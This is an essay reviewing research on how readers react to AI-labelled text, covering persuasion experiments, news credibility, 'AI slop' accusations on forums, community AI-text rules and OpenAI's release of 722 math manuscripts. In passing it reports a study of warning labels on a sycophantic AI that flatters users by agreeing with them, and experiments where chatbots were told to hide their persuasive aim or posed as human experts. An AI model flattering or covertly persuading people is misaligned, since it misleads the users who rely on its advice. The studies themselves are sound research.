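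| Alex (Moderator) | 17.4 |

Groups with a moderator bot labelled as AI raised 8% more arguments than groups with no bot, and those whose moderator bot was not labelled as AI raised 13% more. Arguments per participant also rose significantly with either moderator, but not when the bot acted as an ordinary participant. The AI label made no significant difference in either role. Vuk and colleagues suggest that people may care less about who sends a message than researchers tend to assume, or may have grown used to dealing with AI.

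However, the moderator bot added 2.0 arguments per group without the AI label and 1.2 with it. That difference may be due to chance, but the experiment can't rule out that the label considerably reduced the bot's effect. GPT-4o counted the arguments, and two of the researchers agreed with its coding in 80% of the comments they checked.

Even so, the groups with a labelled moderator raised more arguments, and people who stopped reading whenever they saw "AI" could not have responded to the bot's suggestions. The researchers counted arguments but did not judge how well people used them, so participants may have repeated the suggestions without thinking hard about them. The bot's messages were only a sentence or two long, and participants had to contribute to the discussion to be paid, so skipping the messages would have saved them a few seconds and left them with less to say.

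In the second experiment, people in groups with a moderator bot felt that the discussion represented people's views less well, whether or not they knew the moderator was AI. They also felt that chances to contribute were less equal, although the actual balance of comments had not changed. Vuk and colleagues think the bot's suggestions may have seemed like interruptions, because it chose them at random from the missing arguments, regardless of what the group was discussing.

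## Effects of the label on credibility and persuasion

Readers who weigh an argument may still give it less credence because a machine wrote it. In some studies, people rate a text, for example for accuracy, and an AI label usually lowers those ratings a little. In others, people give their views on the subject before and after reading, and in most of these a plain AI label has no detectable effect on how much those views change.

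### The same policy message under three labels

The fullest test of written persuasion is the experiment summarised by Stanford HAI, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026). It analysed responses from 1,601 Americans, collected in July 2024. Participants rated their agreement with one of four policy statements, such as "College athletes should be paid salaries", from 0 to 100. They then read a message of about 100 words, written by GPT-4o, that supported the statement, and rated their agreement again. The messages used statistics and quotations from experts. The one about athletes, for example, gave the market value of an average college football player as $178,000 a year.

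In a 2025 preprint, Gallegos and colleagues credited the message to "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", to a human policy expert or to nobody. To make the labels more convincing, they invited participants to pick one of ten supposed AI models or experts. Of the people who saw either label, 92.0% believed it. In the group without a label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure.

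The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The preprint gives these averages for each label:

| Stated author | Change in support (points) | Accuracy rating (out of 100) | Willingness to share (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.44 | 63.5 | 43.9 |
| Human policy expert | 10.73 | 64.8 | 45.7 |
| None | 9.35 | 63.9 | 45.6 |

After adjustment for the policy and for people's initial opinions, readers who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label (95% confidence interval from 2.89 less to 0.80 more). They moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label (from 1.73 less to 1.96 more). Neither difference is significant. Gallegos and colleagues consider the comparison with no label more relevant to policy, since human writing would normally stay unlabelled under a labelling law. By that comparison, the AI label is unlikely to have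 reduced the message's effect by more than about a fifth.

When the researchers left out people who had not believed their label, the difference between the AI and human labels came closer to statistical significance but still fell just short. Among the remaining 1,515 people, readers shifted 1.82 points less with the AI label than with the human label (from 3.74 less to 0.10 more, P = 0.063). Human experts may therefore have a small advantage. But the researchers excluded 57 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group. Some readers who found the message unconvincing may have decided that no human expert could have written it, and leaving them out would raise the human-label group's average. Even in this smaller sample, readers shifted about as much with the AI label as with no label.

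Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose fact-heavy messages about policies that people seldom argue about. A personal appeal might lose more of its force from an AI label, because it relies on someone having lived through what it describes.

### Chatbots that people take for humans

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues asked 955 participants to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, failing that, another belief that experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against that belief for two rounds. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI, and the others to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no significant difference between the AI and "expert" groups.

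The deception only partly worked. In comments afterwards, 45% of the "expert" group clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the others wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. People in the "expert" group were also more likely to drop out (47.5% against 42.7%), but the result held even when the researchers assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind.

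In August 2026, a study of health-related conspiracy beliefs contradicted the 2025 paper *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* on the effect of an AI label. For the 2026 study, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot and colleagues recruited people with negative views of COVID-19 vaccines to debate a conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers presented the chatbot either as an AI or as a person, such as a journalist, but gave it the same instructions in both cases. Participants' confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points with the AI label and 12.9 with the human one.

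The size of that gap is uncertain because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, leaving 182 in the human-label group. If those 87 responded like the people who knew they were talking to an AI, including them would reduce the gap from 5.9 points to about 4. If they did not change their minds at all, the gap would be under 2 points.

Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the earlier one because health matters more to people personally and because people may have become warier of AI. Their participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, whereas in Lu and colleagues' experiments ChatGPT seemed less biased than a human expert.

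An AI label may reduce persuasion only a little when readers would otherwise attribute the text to a stranger, and more when they would attribute it to a trusted specialist. In *Artificial Influence?*, ChatGPT argued against false or unsupported beliefs held by 1,690 Americans. Compared with people who thought they were talking to another survey participant, those who thought they were talking to an expert lost significantly more certainty in their beliefs, but those who knew they were talking to ChatGPT did not.

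### Disclosing what the machine is for

Identifying a chatbot as AI has much less effect on persuasion than revealing its instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Without disclosure, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100. With a prominent "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout, it rose by 13.1. It rose by only 6.3 in a third group, which saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions to persuade them and hide that aim.

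The plain label gave people almost no new information, since 98–99% of every group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how readers respond when a label shows that AI wrote an article they would otherwise assume a journalist wrote.

The third group reported more counter-arguing and thought the conversation more manipulative, which shows that a disclosure can make people resist an argument. The researchers disclosed the chatbot's aim, method and secrecy together, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered most. The result fits the finding in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* that ChatGPT persuades people less after they are warned that it is biased against their party. If readers came to assume that AI text usually serves a hidden agenda,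 a plain AI label might start to have a similar effect.

### Lower ratings for headlines and news

The main evidence that the label lowers ratings comes from research on news. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, run in 2023, Americans saw 16 headlines styled as Facebook posts. Half were true and half false, and ChatGPT had written eight of the 16. Some participants rated the headlines' accuracy, and others rated how willing they would be to share them.

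An AI label lowered these ratings by about 2.7% of the scale, with similar reductions for true and false headlines and for human and AI ones. A "false" label lowered them by 9.3%. Participants could still tell true headlines from false ones. Without labels, they rated true headlines 1.32 points above false ones on a six-point scale, while labelling ChatGPT's headlines reduced their perceived accuracy by only about 0.2 points. People had rated ChatGPT's unlabelled headlines about 0.2 points more accurate than the human-written ones, so the label roughly cancelled that advantage.

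The second experiment, in March 2024, tested what people thought the label meant. The label lowered ratings when participants were given no definition of it, or when the researchers said that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. It had no significant effect when the researchers said that AI had only polished a journalist's article, or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. People apparently assume that "AI-generated" means no human was involved.

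Later work confirmed the lower ratings but found they had limited consequences. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025, revised 2026), Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt surveyed 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. The sample came from a panel recruited from randomly chosen addresses, so it represents the public better than volunteers on a survey website would. Participants read an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. Half saw a version that ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

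The label lowered the article's accuracy rating by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or 4% of the range. Interest in learning more about basic income fell by 3% of the range. Support for the policy fell by only 0.02 points on a five-point scale, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). General concern about misinformation did not change significantly either.

Before the article, a random half of the participants read a short explanation of generative AI and how news organisations use it. This reduced the accuracy penalty, although Wang and colleagues had expected it to make people more suspicious of the label. From their figures, the penalty was about 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. Much of the penalty in 2024 may therefore have come from unfamiliarity with AI. More people now use AI, which could have reduced the penalty, but familiarity could also have taught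 readers to distrust AI text, as Ballot and colleagues suspect.

The result for policy support is less informative than it looks, because the experiment can't show how persuasive the article was. Everyone read it, and the researchers asked for opinions only afterwards. If the article hardly changed anyone's mind, the label had little persuasive effect to reduce. Gallegos and colleagues' experiment doesn't have this problem, because their messages clearly changed people's opinions.

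### Why ratings can fall while persuasion does not

A small drop in credibility should cause only a very small drop in persuasion. Suppose readers change their minds in proportion to how accurate they think a message is, and that a message with an accuracy rating of 64 out of 100 moves them 10 points. If a label lowers the rating to 60, about the size of drop that Wang and colleagues found, the message should move readers

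10 × 60 ÷ 64 ≈ 9.4 points.

The loss is 0.6 points, well within the margin of error of every experiment described so far. Readers could be consistently discounting labelled text without any of these experiments detecting the effect on readers' opinions.

People can also learn from a text they only partly trust. A reader who doubts the $178,000 figure may still realise for the first time that universities earn a lot from their athletes. That is a reason to pay the athletes, and it doesn't depend on who pointed it out.

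People rating the accuracy of a labelled headline they can't check have few clues besides the label, whereas people asked whether they support basic income can also think about taxes, work and poverty. Wang and colleagues suggest that support for a policy reflects long-standing political views, which a single article or label is unlikely to shift.

Stronger warnings also reduce trust more than influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI that tends to flatter users by agreeing with them. Among 2,610 participants, warnings about this tendency lowered trust in the AI and made it seem less objective, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced people. A label saying only that it was an AI did not significantly change people's views of it.

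*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people in total. A misleading AI-generated article influenced participants' reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. Warning people beforehand made them trust AI-generated information less in general but did not significantly reduce the article's influence, while correcting the misinformation did. Readers who say they distrust AI may therefore be less protected from its mistakes than they think.

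### Other reasons why the results differ

The largest penalties come from experiments in which people predict someone else's reaction. Teigen and colleagues asked how likely a fictional character was to be persuaded, and the average scores out of 100 were:

| Stated source | Health | Finance | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 56 | 50 | 55 |
| AI trained on specialist data | 57 | 55 | 62 |
| Average UK citizen | 71 | 63 | 66 |
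| Human expert | 77 | 69 | 73 |

The plain AI scored between 12 and 15 points below the average citizen, although the gap for politics was not quite statistically significant. Karabelnicoff and Madsen, who found that a ChatGPT label reduced persuasion by about 7 points, also asked for predictions about a fictional person. When people report their own opinions, most gaps in the experiments described here are close to zero, and the largest, found by Ballot and colleagues, is 5.9 points. Participants may expect others to be more hostile to AI than they are themselves. No experiment has tested this by asking people for both their own opinion and a prediction about someone else's on the same text. Teigen and colleagues also had no unlabelled group, so some of the gap they found may come from extra trust in humans.

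Predictions about other people can't explain the lower accuracy ratings, though. Participants in Altay and Gilardi's and Wang and colleagues' studies gave their own judgments and still rated labelled text as less accurate.

Flattering wording is a weaker explanation. Gallegos and colleagues described their AI as an expert, which might have offset people's distrust. Teigen and colleagues compared a specialist AI label with a plain one. The specialist AI scored a little higher on all three subjects, but none of the differences was significant. With only about 50 people seeing each label, the study could have missed a modest benefit. But labels without the word "expert" can evidently leave opinions unchanged too. Wang and colleagues found no effect on policy support with the name "ChatGPT", and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found none with "AI-generated".

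Wang and colleagues found a penalty for a whole article at least as large as the one Altay and Gilardi found for headlines, even though a label might be expected to matter more for a headline, which gives readers little else to judge. The length of Gallegos and colleagues' messages therefore doesn't by itself explain why they found no significant drop in accuracy ratings. The named sources and quotations in the messages may have reassured readers. The published averages also suggest that the AI label could have lowered accuracy ratings by up to about 2.7 points out of 100 compared with no label, which is less than Wang and colleagues found but about the same as the effect on headlines.

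Low statistical power explains some of the disagreement but not the largest differences. Gallegos and colleagues planned for about 1,500 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the AI and human labels. Detecting a 0.6-point loss, one-fifth as large, would take 25 times as many participants, or about 37,500, because the required sample grows with the square of the precision. But their experiment would almost certainly have detected a label effect as large as the 12-to-15-point drop in support in Teigen and colleagues' study.

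Rauchfleisch and Jungherr decided in advance that an effect smaller than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter. Their data ruled out anything larger, which is stronger evidence against a meaningful effect than a non-significant difference alone. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes an older meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, which pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. It found that AI and human sources had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, but that AI had less effect on people's stated intentions. Most of those experiments predate modern chatbots, so they show mainly that the weak effect on attitudes is not new.

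### What readers infer about the writer

A label can change what readers believe about how a text was made without changing how much they like it. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) recruited 300 Americans to each read one of two 200-word stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Above the story, some saw the name of a supposed American fiction writer, others saw "Claude, an AI system specialized in creative writing", and the rest saw no author. The researchers analysed ratings from the 254 people who correctly recalled the author line and answered a question about the story.

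Readers rated the stories similarly for creativity, enjoyment and originality, and were about equally willing to recommend them. On a combined seven-point scale, the stories averaged 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. The experiment was too small to detect slight differences, but the unlabelled stories scored lowest, so there is no sign that naming an AI as the author lowered ratings.

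People who read the same story guessed that its author had worked on it for an average of 148 minutes with the human label, 75 with no label and 6 with the AI label. These averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very long guesses.

People who guessed that a story had taken longer to write also tended to enjoy it more, including those who thought Claude had written it. If perceived effort increased enjoyment, the AI label should have reduced enjoyment by lowering estimates of effort, but on average it did not detectably do so. People who enjoyed the story may have assumed that it took longer, or something else about the AI label, such as surprise at the quality, may have offset the lower estimate of effort. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign how long people are told each story took.

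Although the averages were similar, Todasco and Cesare found that people with positive views of AI were much more willing to recommend the AI-labelled story than people with negative views. Only the sceptics preferred the story when it was labelled as human-written.

Of the 300 people recruited, 43 (14.3%) could not correctly identify the stated author. Of these, 42 answered the question about the story correctly, so they had evidently taken in the text but not the label above it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, where a banner stayed on screen throughout, 97.8% of people remembered the plain AI label.

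When an AI label does harm, it may damage readers' opinion of the author more than their opinion of the text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Irene Rae in which an AI label did not change readers' trust in the quality of a text, but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working. It also describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations were trusted less when they disclosed that they had used AI. Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, found something similar for news in an experiment with 207 people. Participants rated AI as a less credible source, but the label did not make them feel more manipulated. Authors who disclose AI use may therefore damage their reputations even if their arguments persuade as many readers as before.

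### People who are paid to read cannot skip

Participants in these experiments had agreed to read or chat for a survey, usually for money. Gallegos and colleagues paid participants $15 an hour, had them tick a box saying "I have read this information carefully", and excluded those who failed an attention check. Wang and colleagues told participants to read the article carefully and placed the label at the end, so it could not discourage anyone from starting. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to complete two rounds of conversation before moving on.

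These are sensible ways to measure discounting, because researchers need to know that people have seen the argument. But they don't measure how much influence a text loses when its label discourages people from reading it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that people could ignore a real campaign, and that their experiment cannot show whether disclosure affects whether people choose to engage.

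Lower ratings may matter more for whether people read a labelled text than for whether it persuades them. Wang and colleagues' label did not change support for basic income but made people less interested in learning about it. Warnings about flattery made people say they were less likely to use the AI again, and warnings about political bias made them less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. These are only stated intentions, and the basic AI disclosure did not significantly change whether people expected to return to the flattering AI. But someone who finds one labelled article slightly less accurate might decide not to open the next, and an experiment that ends after the first article can't detect that.

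## Accusations and rules in online and research communities

Readers of forums and preprint servers are not paid to finish what they start, and few leave a record when they stop at a label. Many do say in public that they think a machine wrote something, and researchers can count those comments. From the counts, researchers can learn a good deal about accusers but almost nothing about how many people stopped reading.

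### How "AI slop" became the usual insult

The word "slop" is about six centuries old and once meant waste or animal feed. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, found it on the anonymous forum 4chan as early as February 2010, and during that decade people there used it for films and other culture they considered lazy and all alike. People began applying it to AI images when tools such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared. In June 2025 Cambridge Dictionary added a definition: online content "of very low quality, especially when it is created by artificial intelligence". By that definition, people can also write slop, and not all AI content is slop. Some of the Reddit users whose posts Li and Banks analysed likewise argued that good AI content didn't deserve the label.

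People don't agree on which texts are "slop". In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) had three professional copy-editors judge the same 45 news articles and 10 answers to search queries. On average the editors called about 36% of the articles slop. Two people who called texts slop at random 36% of the time would agree on about 54% of them, and the editors agreed hardly more often than that. They agreed much more about which passages were at fault, with overlaps of 64% to 80% between pairs of editors. Calling a text "slop" therefore conveys little more than a private reaction unless the reader also quotes the faulty passage, which others can check.

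### Counting the accusations

Miklian and Katsos (2026), in *That's AI Slop, You Bot!*, searched 25 million comments posted between 2023 and 2026 on Reddit and on Hacker News, a technology forum, for ones that seemed to accuse somebody of using AI. Their search patterns could also match comments about AI slop in general, so they had a language model judge a sample of 7,500. They then sorted 300 confirmed accusations by what the accuser was doing, such as mocking the writer or policing who could take part.

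The share of accusations that used a pejorative label rose more than tenfold on both sites, and "slop" now makes up 94% of those labels. To check whether commenters had grown more suspicious of each other in general, Miklian and Katsos tracked older words for fake participation, such as "shill" (someone paid to praise a product) and "astroturf" (a campaign posing as a grassroots movement). They found no comparable rise in those words.

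The tenfold figure is about tone. It doesn't mean that accusations of AI use became ten times as common, because a share can rise without the total rising. Someone who wrote "ChatGPT wrote this" in 2023 may now express the same suspicion more contemptuously by writing "AI slop".

The most informative part of the study compares 421 comments that drew an accusation with 2,048 similar comments that didn't. If accusers were reacting to features of prose that are more common in AI text than in human text, human comments with those features should have drawn more accusations. But the features did not predict which human comments drew an accusation. By a rough calculation that ignores the matching, the samples gave an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.15 standard deviations.

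Miklian and Katsos conclude that the accusations do not really screen for AI. The matched test does not support so strong a conclusion, because it covers only human comments and so describes only the accusers' mistakes. As a hypothetical example, suppose that AI wrote 50 of 1,000 comments, and that accusers pick out 30 of those along with 20 human ones. Three-fifths of the accusations would be right, even if nothing in the style of the 20 human comments explained why accusers chose them. Accusers may also rely on evidence outside the prose, such as a new account posting ten long replies in ten minutes.

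Still, a high success rate would be surprising. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites six experiments with 4,600 participants in which people identified AI-written self-descriptions 50–52% of the time, no better than guessing. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. People who use language models for writing every day do much better. A technology forum probably has more of them than most places, but a reader who sees an accusation can't tell whether one of them made it.

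None of this measures how often readers skip a text. An accuser has usually read some of the comment and stayed to reply, while a reader who left at the first suspicion wrote nothing. The counts also don't show whether an accusation led others to pass over the comment. Comparing votes and replies before and after the word "slop" appeared would come closer to measuring that, especially if the comparison included accusations that later turned out to be false.

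The insult "bot" has a similar history. In *You Are a Bot!*, Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner studied accusations on Twitter and found that the word had shifted from its technical meaning, an account that posts automatically, towards use as an insult in polarised arguments. Calling someone a bot denies that there is a person to argue with. If the meaning of "AI slop" shifts in the same way, a reader who sees it under a post will learn that someone disliked the post, but little about who wrote it.

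### Defending status or saving time

Miklian and Katsos see the accusations as gatekeeping. Now that fluent prose is easy to produce, readers want another way to tell whose writing deserves attention. Non-experts can't detect AI text reliably, so a public accusation serves as a substitute. It can show which side the accuser is on whether or not it is accurate. Miklian and Katsos therefore doubt that better detection software would end the accusations.

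Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, made a more pointed version of this argument in a 2025 essay, *AI Could Have Written This*, whose subtitle calls the phrase a "classist slur". Sarkar uses the term "AI shaming" for comparing someone's work to AI output as an insult, voicing suspicion that they used AI, and blaming AI for poor work. People who do this usually cite AI's harms to society, its technical limits or its lack of creativity, but Sarkar thinks the deeper cause is class anxiety. In this account, skill with words has helped middle-class professionals keep their position, and they shame AI users to preserve the class boundary because AI lets outsiders produce similar work.

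The idea that class anxiety drives accusations fits one earlier finding well. Röttger and colleagues' readers took AI-assisted writers for members of more privileged groups, so AI does blur a marker of class. But if the idea is right, accusations should fall mostly on newcomers and outsiders, and Miklian and Katsos's matched test doesn't show that. The test rules out one explanation for which human comments accusers choose, but it doesn't establish another. People also use the word to criticise those with more power than they have. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, quote a software developer who used it for the results of a management push to adopt AI tools, which doesn't fit well with the aim of keeping outsiders out.

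Baltes and colleagues analysed 1,154 posts by developers on Reddit and Hacker News, and most of what they report about reviewers concerns time. In software projects, someone who wants to change shared code submits a "pull request", which another developer reviews before the change is accepted. One team of six reviewers was receiving 30 pull requests a day. One developer felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Another asked some colleagues what their code did and found that they didn't know.

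Baltes and colleagues call this a tragedy of the commons. Each contributor saves time by using AI, but reviewers, who in open-source projects are often volunteers, have to check the results. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after they had spent time on AI-generated reports, none of them valid.

These posts can't show how common the complaint is. The researchers searched for "AI slop", so the sample leans heavily towards people who already disliked it, as The Decoder's *Study maps developer frustration over AI slop* points out. The posts also date from 2025, and coding models have improved a great deal since. That weakens the complaints about bugs more than the complaints about volume, because a team that gets thirty pull requests a day still has to read them, even if they are good.

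Lack of time explains why readers refuse to read AI text better than it explains why they accuse writers of using AI. A reader who wants to save time can scroll past, whereas typing "AI slop" takes time. Making the accusation to save time makes sense only if the accuser wants to warn other readers or discourage the writer from doing it again. Status therefore probably seems more important in comment sections than it is in people's reactions to AI text generally, since people who are merely busy leave without commenting. The same person can also care about both status and time. One Hacker News commenter told people who wanted an impressive record of contributions to learn software engineering first, and added that they "shouldn't steal open source maintainers' time with AI slop".

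Forum moderators are less free than other readers to skip posts, because somebody has to check them. *Forget AI slop. We're entering our generative smog era* (Boran, 2026) describes interviews by Cornell researchers with 15 Reddit moderators who together oversee more than a hundred forums. The moderators complained of worse posts, disruption to how members deal with each other, and problems in running the forums.

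### Which writers fall under suspicion

Dibia's study of Amazon reviews shows that readers can mean two different things by "AI-generated". It covers 863 critical reviews (three stars or fewer) of 78 bestselling books. In 4.4% of the reviews, the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. The rate was 35% for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews) and below 6% in every other category.

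Some of these reviewers meant only that the writing was shallow or formulaic, which could be said of any book. A few of the programming and security books they labelled AI-made came out before ChatGPT, so the charge can't be literally true of those. But for a handful of self-published books, several reviewers independently gave concrete evidence, such as an author who seemed not to exist or pages of chatbot replies. Anyone can check whether an author exists, so a label based on that is far better than one based on a hunch about style.

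The high rate for books about generative AI has at least two possible causes, which Dibia can't separate: the subject may make readers suspect AI writing, or those books may contain more of it. Most of the reviewers had read enough of the books to dislike them, so their reviews aren't evidence of skipping either. But Dibia collected the reviews that Amazon showed first, which other customers had voted most helpful, so those reviews acted as labels for people still deciding whether to buy.

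*Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) examines 11,882 cases between October 2024 and September 2026 in which editors of English Wikipedia flagged text as AI-generated, along with survey answers from 74 students in Vermont. It argues that people call writing "AI-like" when they judge that it doesn't suit its setting. A sentence about a town's "rich cultural heritage" would pass in a tourist brochure but look suspicious in an encyclopedia. If so, people who haven't yet learned a community's conventions are at particular risk of being falsely accused, because they can sound out of place for reasons unrelated to AI.

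In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2025), Kowe Kadoma, Danaë Metaxa and Mor Naaman report three experiments in which people assessed profiles of fictional freelance writers from different backgrounds. They found only some support for the idea that readers suspect certain groups of using AI more than others. Whatever the writer's background, participants who thought a writer had used AI rated the writing lower and were less inclined to hire the writer.

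The clearer findings of bias are about software. In the research that Vučković cites, detectors wrongly flagged many of the Chinese students' English essays. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that a public detector flagged Reddit posts from autism forums more often than posts from elsewhere. That detector was built around GPT-2, a 2019 model. The researchers also inferred that the writers were autistic from the forums where they posted, so the subject of the posts may account for some of the difference.

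Readers may not share the biases of AI detectors. Machine-like prose did not attract more accusations on Reddit and Hacker News, and it should have if readers reacted to the same regularities in wording as the software. But a reader can still paste a text into a detector and repeat the result in the comments as their own confident opinion, passing on the detector's bias against second-language writers.

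### Rules about AI text

Communities also have to decide in advance how much AI text people should read and who should do the work of making it worth reading. LessWrong's moderators put most of that work on authors in a policy they published in March 2025. They don't want barely edited model output. Under the policy, anyone who writes with AI should spend at least a minute on every 50 words, leave out anything they can't verify or don't understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant.

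At that rate, a 2,000-word essay needs at least 40 minutes. The rule brings back some of the effort that good prose used to signal, although moderators can't see how long anyone took. They can check the style condition, but a careful author might fail it, and a careless one could meet it with a good prompt.

An author can also give readers enough detail to decide for themselves. The LessWrong essay *Models Can't Remember Their Training. Neither Can You* has an unusually full disclosure. Its author takes responsibility for the thesis, claims and prose, lists what each of two Claude models contributed, and puts special brackets around four sentences that a model drafted. A reader who objects to AI prose on principle can skip those four sentences and read the rest.

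Since August 2025, administrators on English Wikipedia have been able to delete a page without the usual discussion if it shows signs that a language model wrote it and nobody reviewed it. These signs include remarks addressed to the person who prompted the model and references to works that don't exist. Somebody still has to read enough of the page to find them.

Volunteers screen submissions to the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, but don't referee them. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section announced that it would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them. The section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and blamed language models for making such papers quick to write.

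This rule applies to human and AI papers alike, so moderators needn't guess who wrote what, and no honest author is accused. But people who write good surveys by hand now have to wait for a journal, whose referees must read the papers instead of the moderators. A year later, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) included news of a preprint cap at arXiv, which also limits the number of papers, whether people or AI wrote them.

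Some developers in Baltes and colleagues' study had adopted similar limits. Their teams refuse pull requests of more than 500 lines, or make authors review their own code before anyone else does. Many developers also endorsed the principle "It's not AI's code, it's my code", which makes the contributor responsible for mistakes. A good AI-written contribution can satisfy all these rules if a person has worked on it and will vouch for it. The curl developers' decision was less selective, because it also ended payments to careful human researchers.

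### How mathematicians chose among 722 papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% of the problems as completely solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The same model wrote all the manuscripts, so an AI label was no help in choosing between them.

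Two days later, Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) began to collect mathematicians' responses. Xiaolei Wu looked first at the section on group theory, Wu's own field, found almost all of the field's major open problems there, and then moved on to topology. Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique of Sauer's in the solutions to two very different problems. Henry Wilton named several personally important problems but had so far only glanced at the solutions. The quality of the writing seemed to vary wildly, and Wilton expected the checking to take months.

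These readers chose what to read by subject and importance. Mathematicians had spent decades deciding which problems mattered, so a reader could tell how valuable a correct solution would be before opening the proof. By the same reasoning as in the earlier calculation of reading time, that made the papers worth reading despite the label. Most AI text gives readers no such way to judge its value in advance. The responses were also voluntary, so mathematicians who ignored the release were probably less likely to send one.

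Wu noticed that some people dismissed the results without disputing any of the proofs. They said the problems solved in their fields had not been so important after all. That sounds more like defending their status than being short of time.

Much of the anger was about OpenAI's conduct. Wilton objected that the papers listed no authors and bypassed journals, and that OpenAI had not disclosed how it chose problems or how often the model failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. The Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, had already accused AI companies of bypassing peer review and using published research without consent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next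 model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*.

One group went further and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). As reported there, the group's statement did not ask mathematicians to stop reading the company's proofs.

### What machine-checked proofs changed

About 45% of the papers came with code for Lean, a proof assistant. An author, human or AI, writes the definitions, theorem and proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean checks that each step follows from the previous ones. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) says this relieves a "trust bottleneck" that exists because no researcher can personally verify every result. Once a proof has passed, the author's reliability is no longer a reason to doubt it. Yudkowsky's argument that good reasoning screens off authority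 applies about as fully here as it can anywhere.

Once a proof passes the check, a sceptical reader needs to examine the statement and its definitions rather than the whole proof. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone formalises it but defines "prime" so that every positive whole number counts. Lean would accept a very short proof, but that proof wouldn't prove Goldbach's conjecture. The reader also has to check that the code doesn't assume the hard part.

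Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, recommends testing AI-written code before relying on it. As of mid-November, nobody had done this systematically for OpenAI's papers. Xena counted about 38 theorems out of 290 (13%) for which the Lean code did not state the paper's main theorem, in a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon. OpenAI had never said that the code did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not confirmed the full result.

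The checks were most useful for showing people where to look for mistakes. Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two needed. The three made up less than 1% of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code, but one day was far too short to find most errors. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

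"Checked in Lean" was therefore a more informative label than "written by AI". It also makes a new kind of skipping reasonable, in which readers accept an argument unread instead of rejecting it. A mathematician who has confirmed that the formal statement is the right one can accept and use a theorem without reading its proof.

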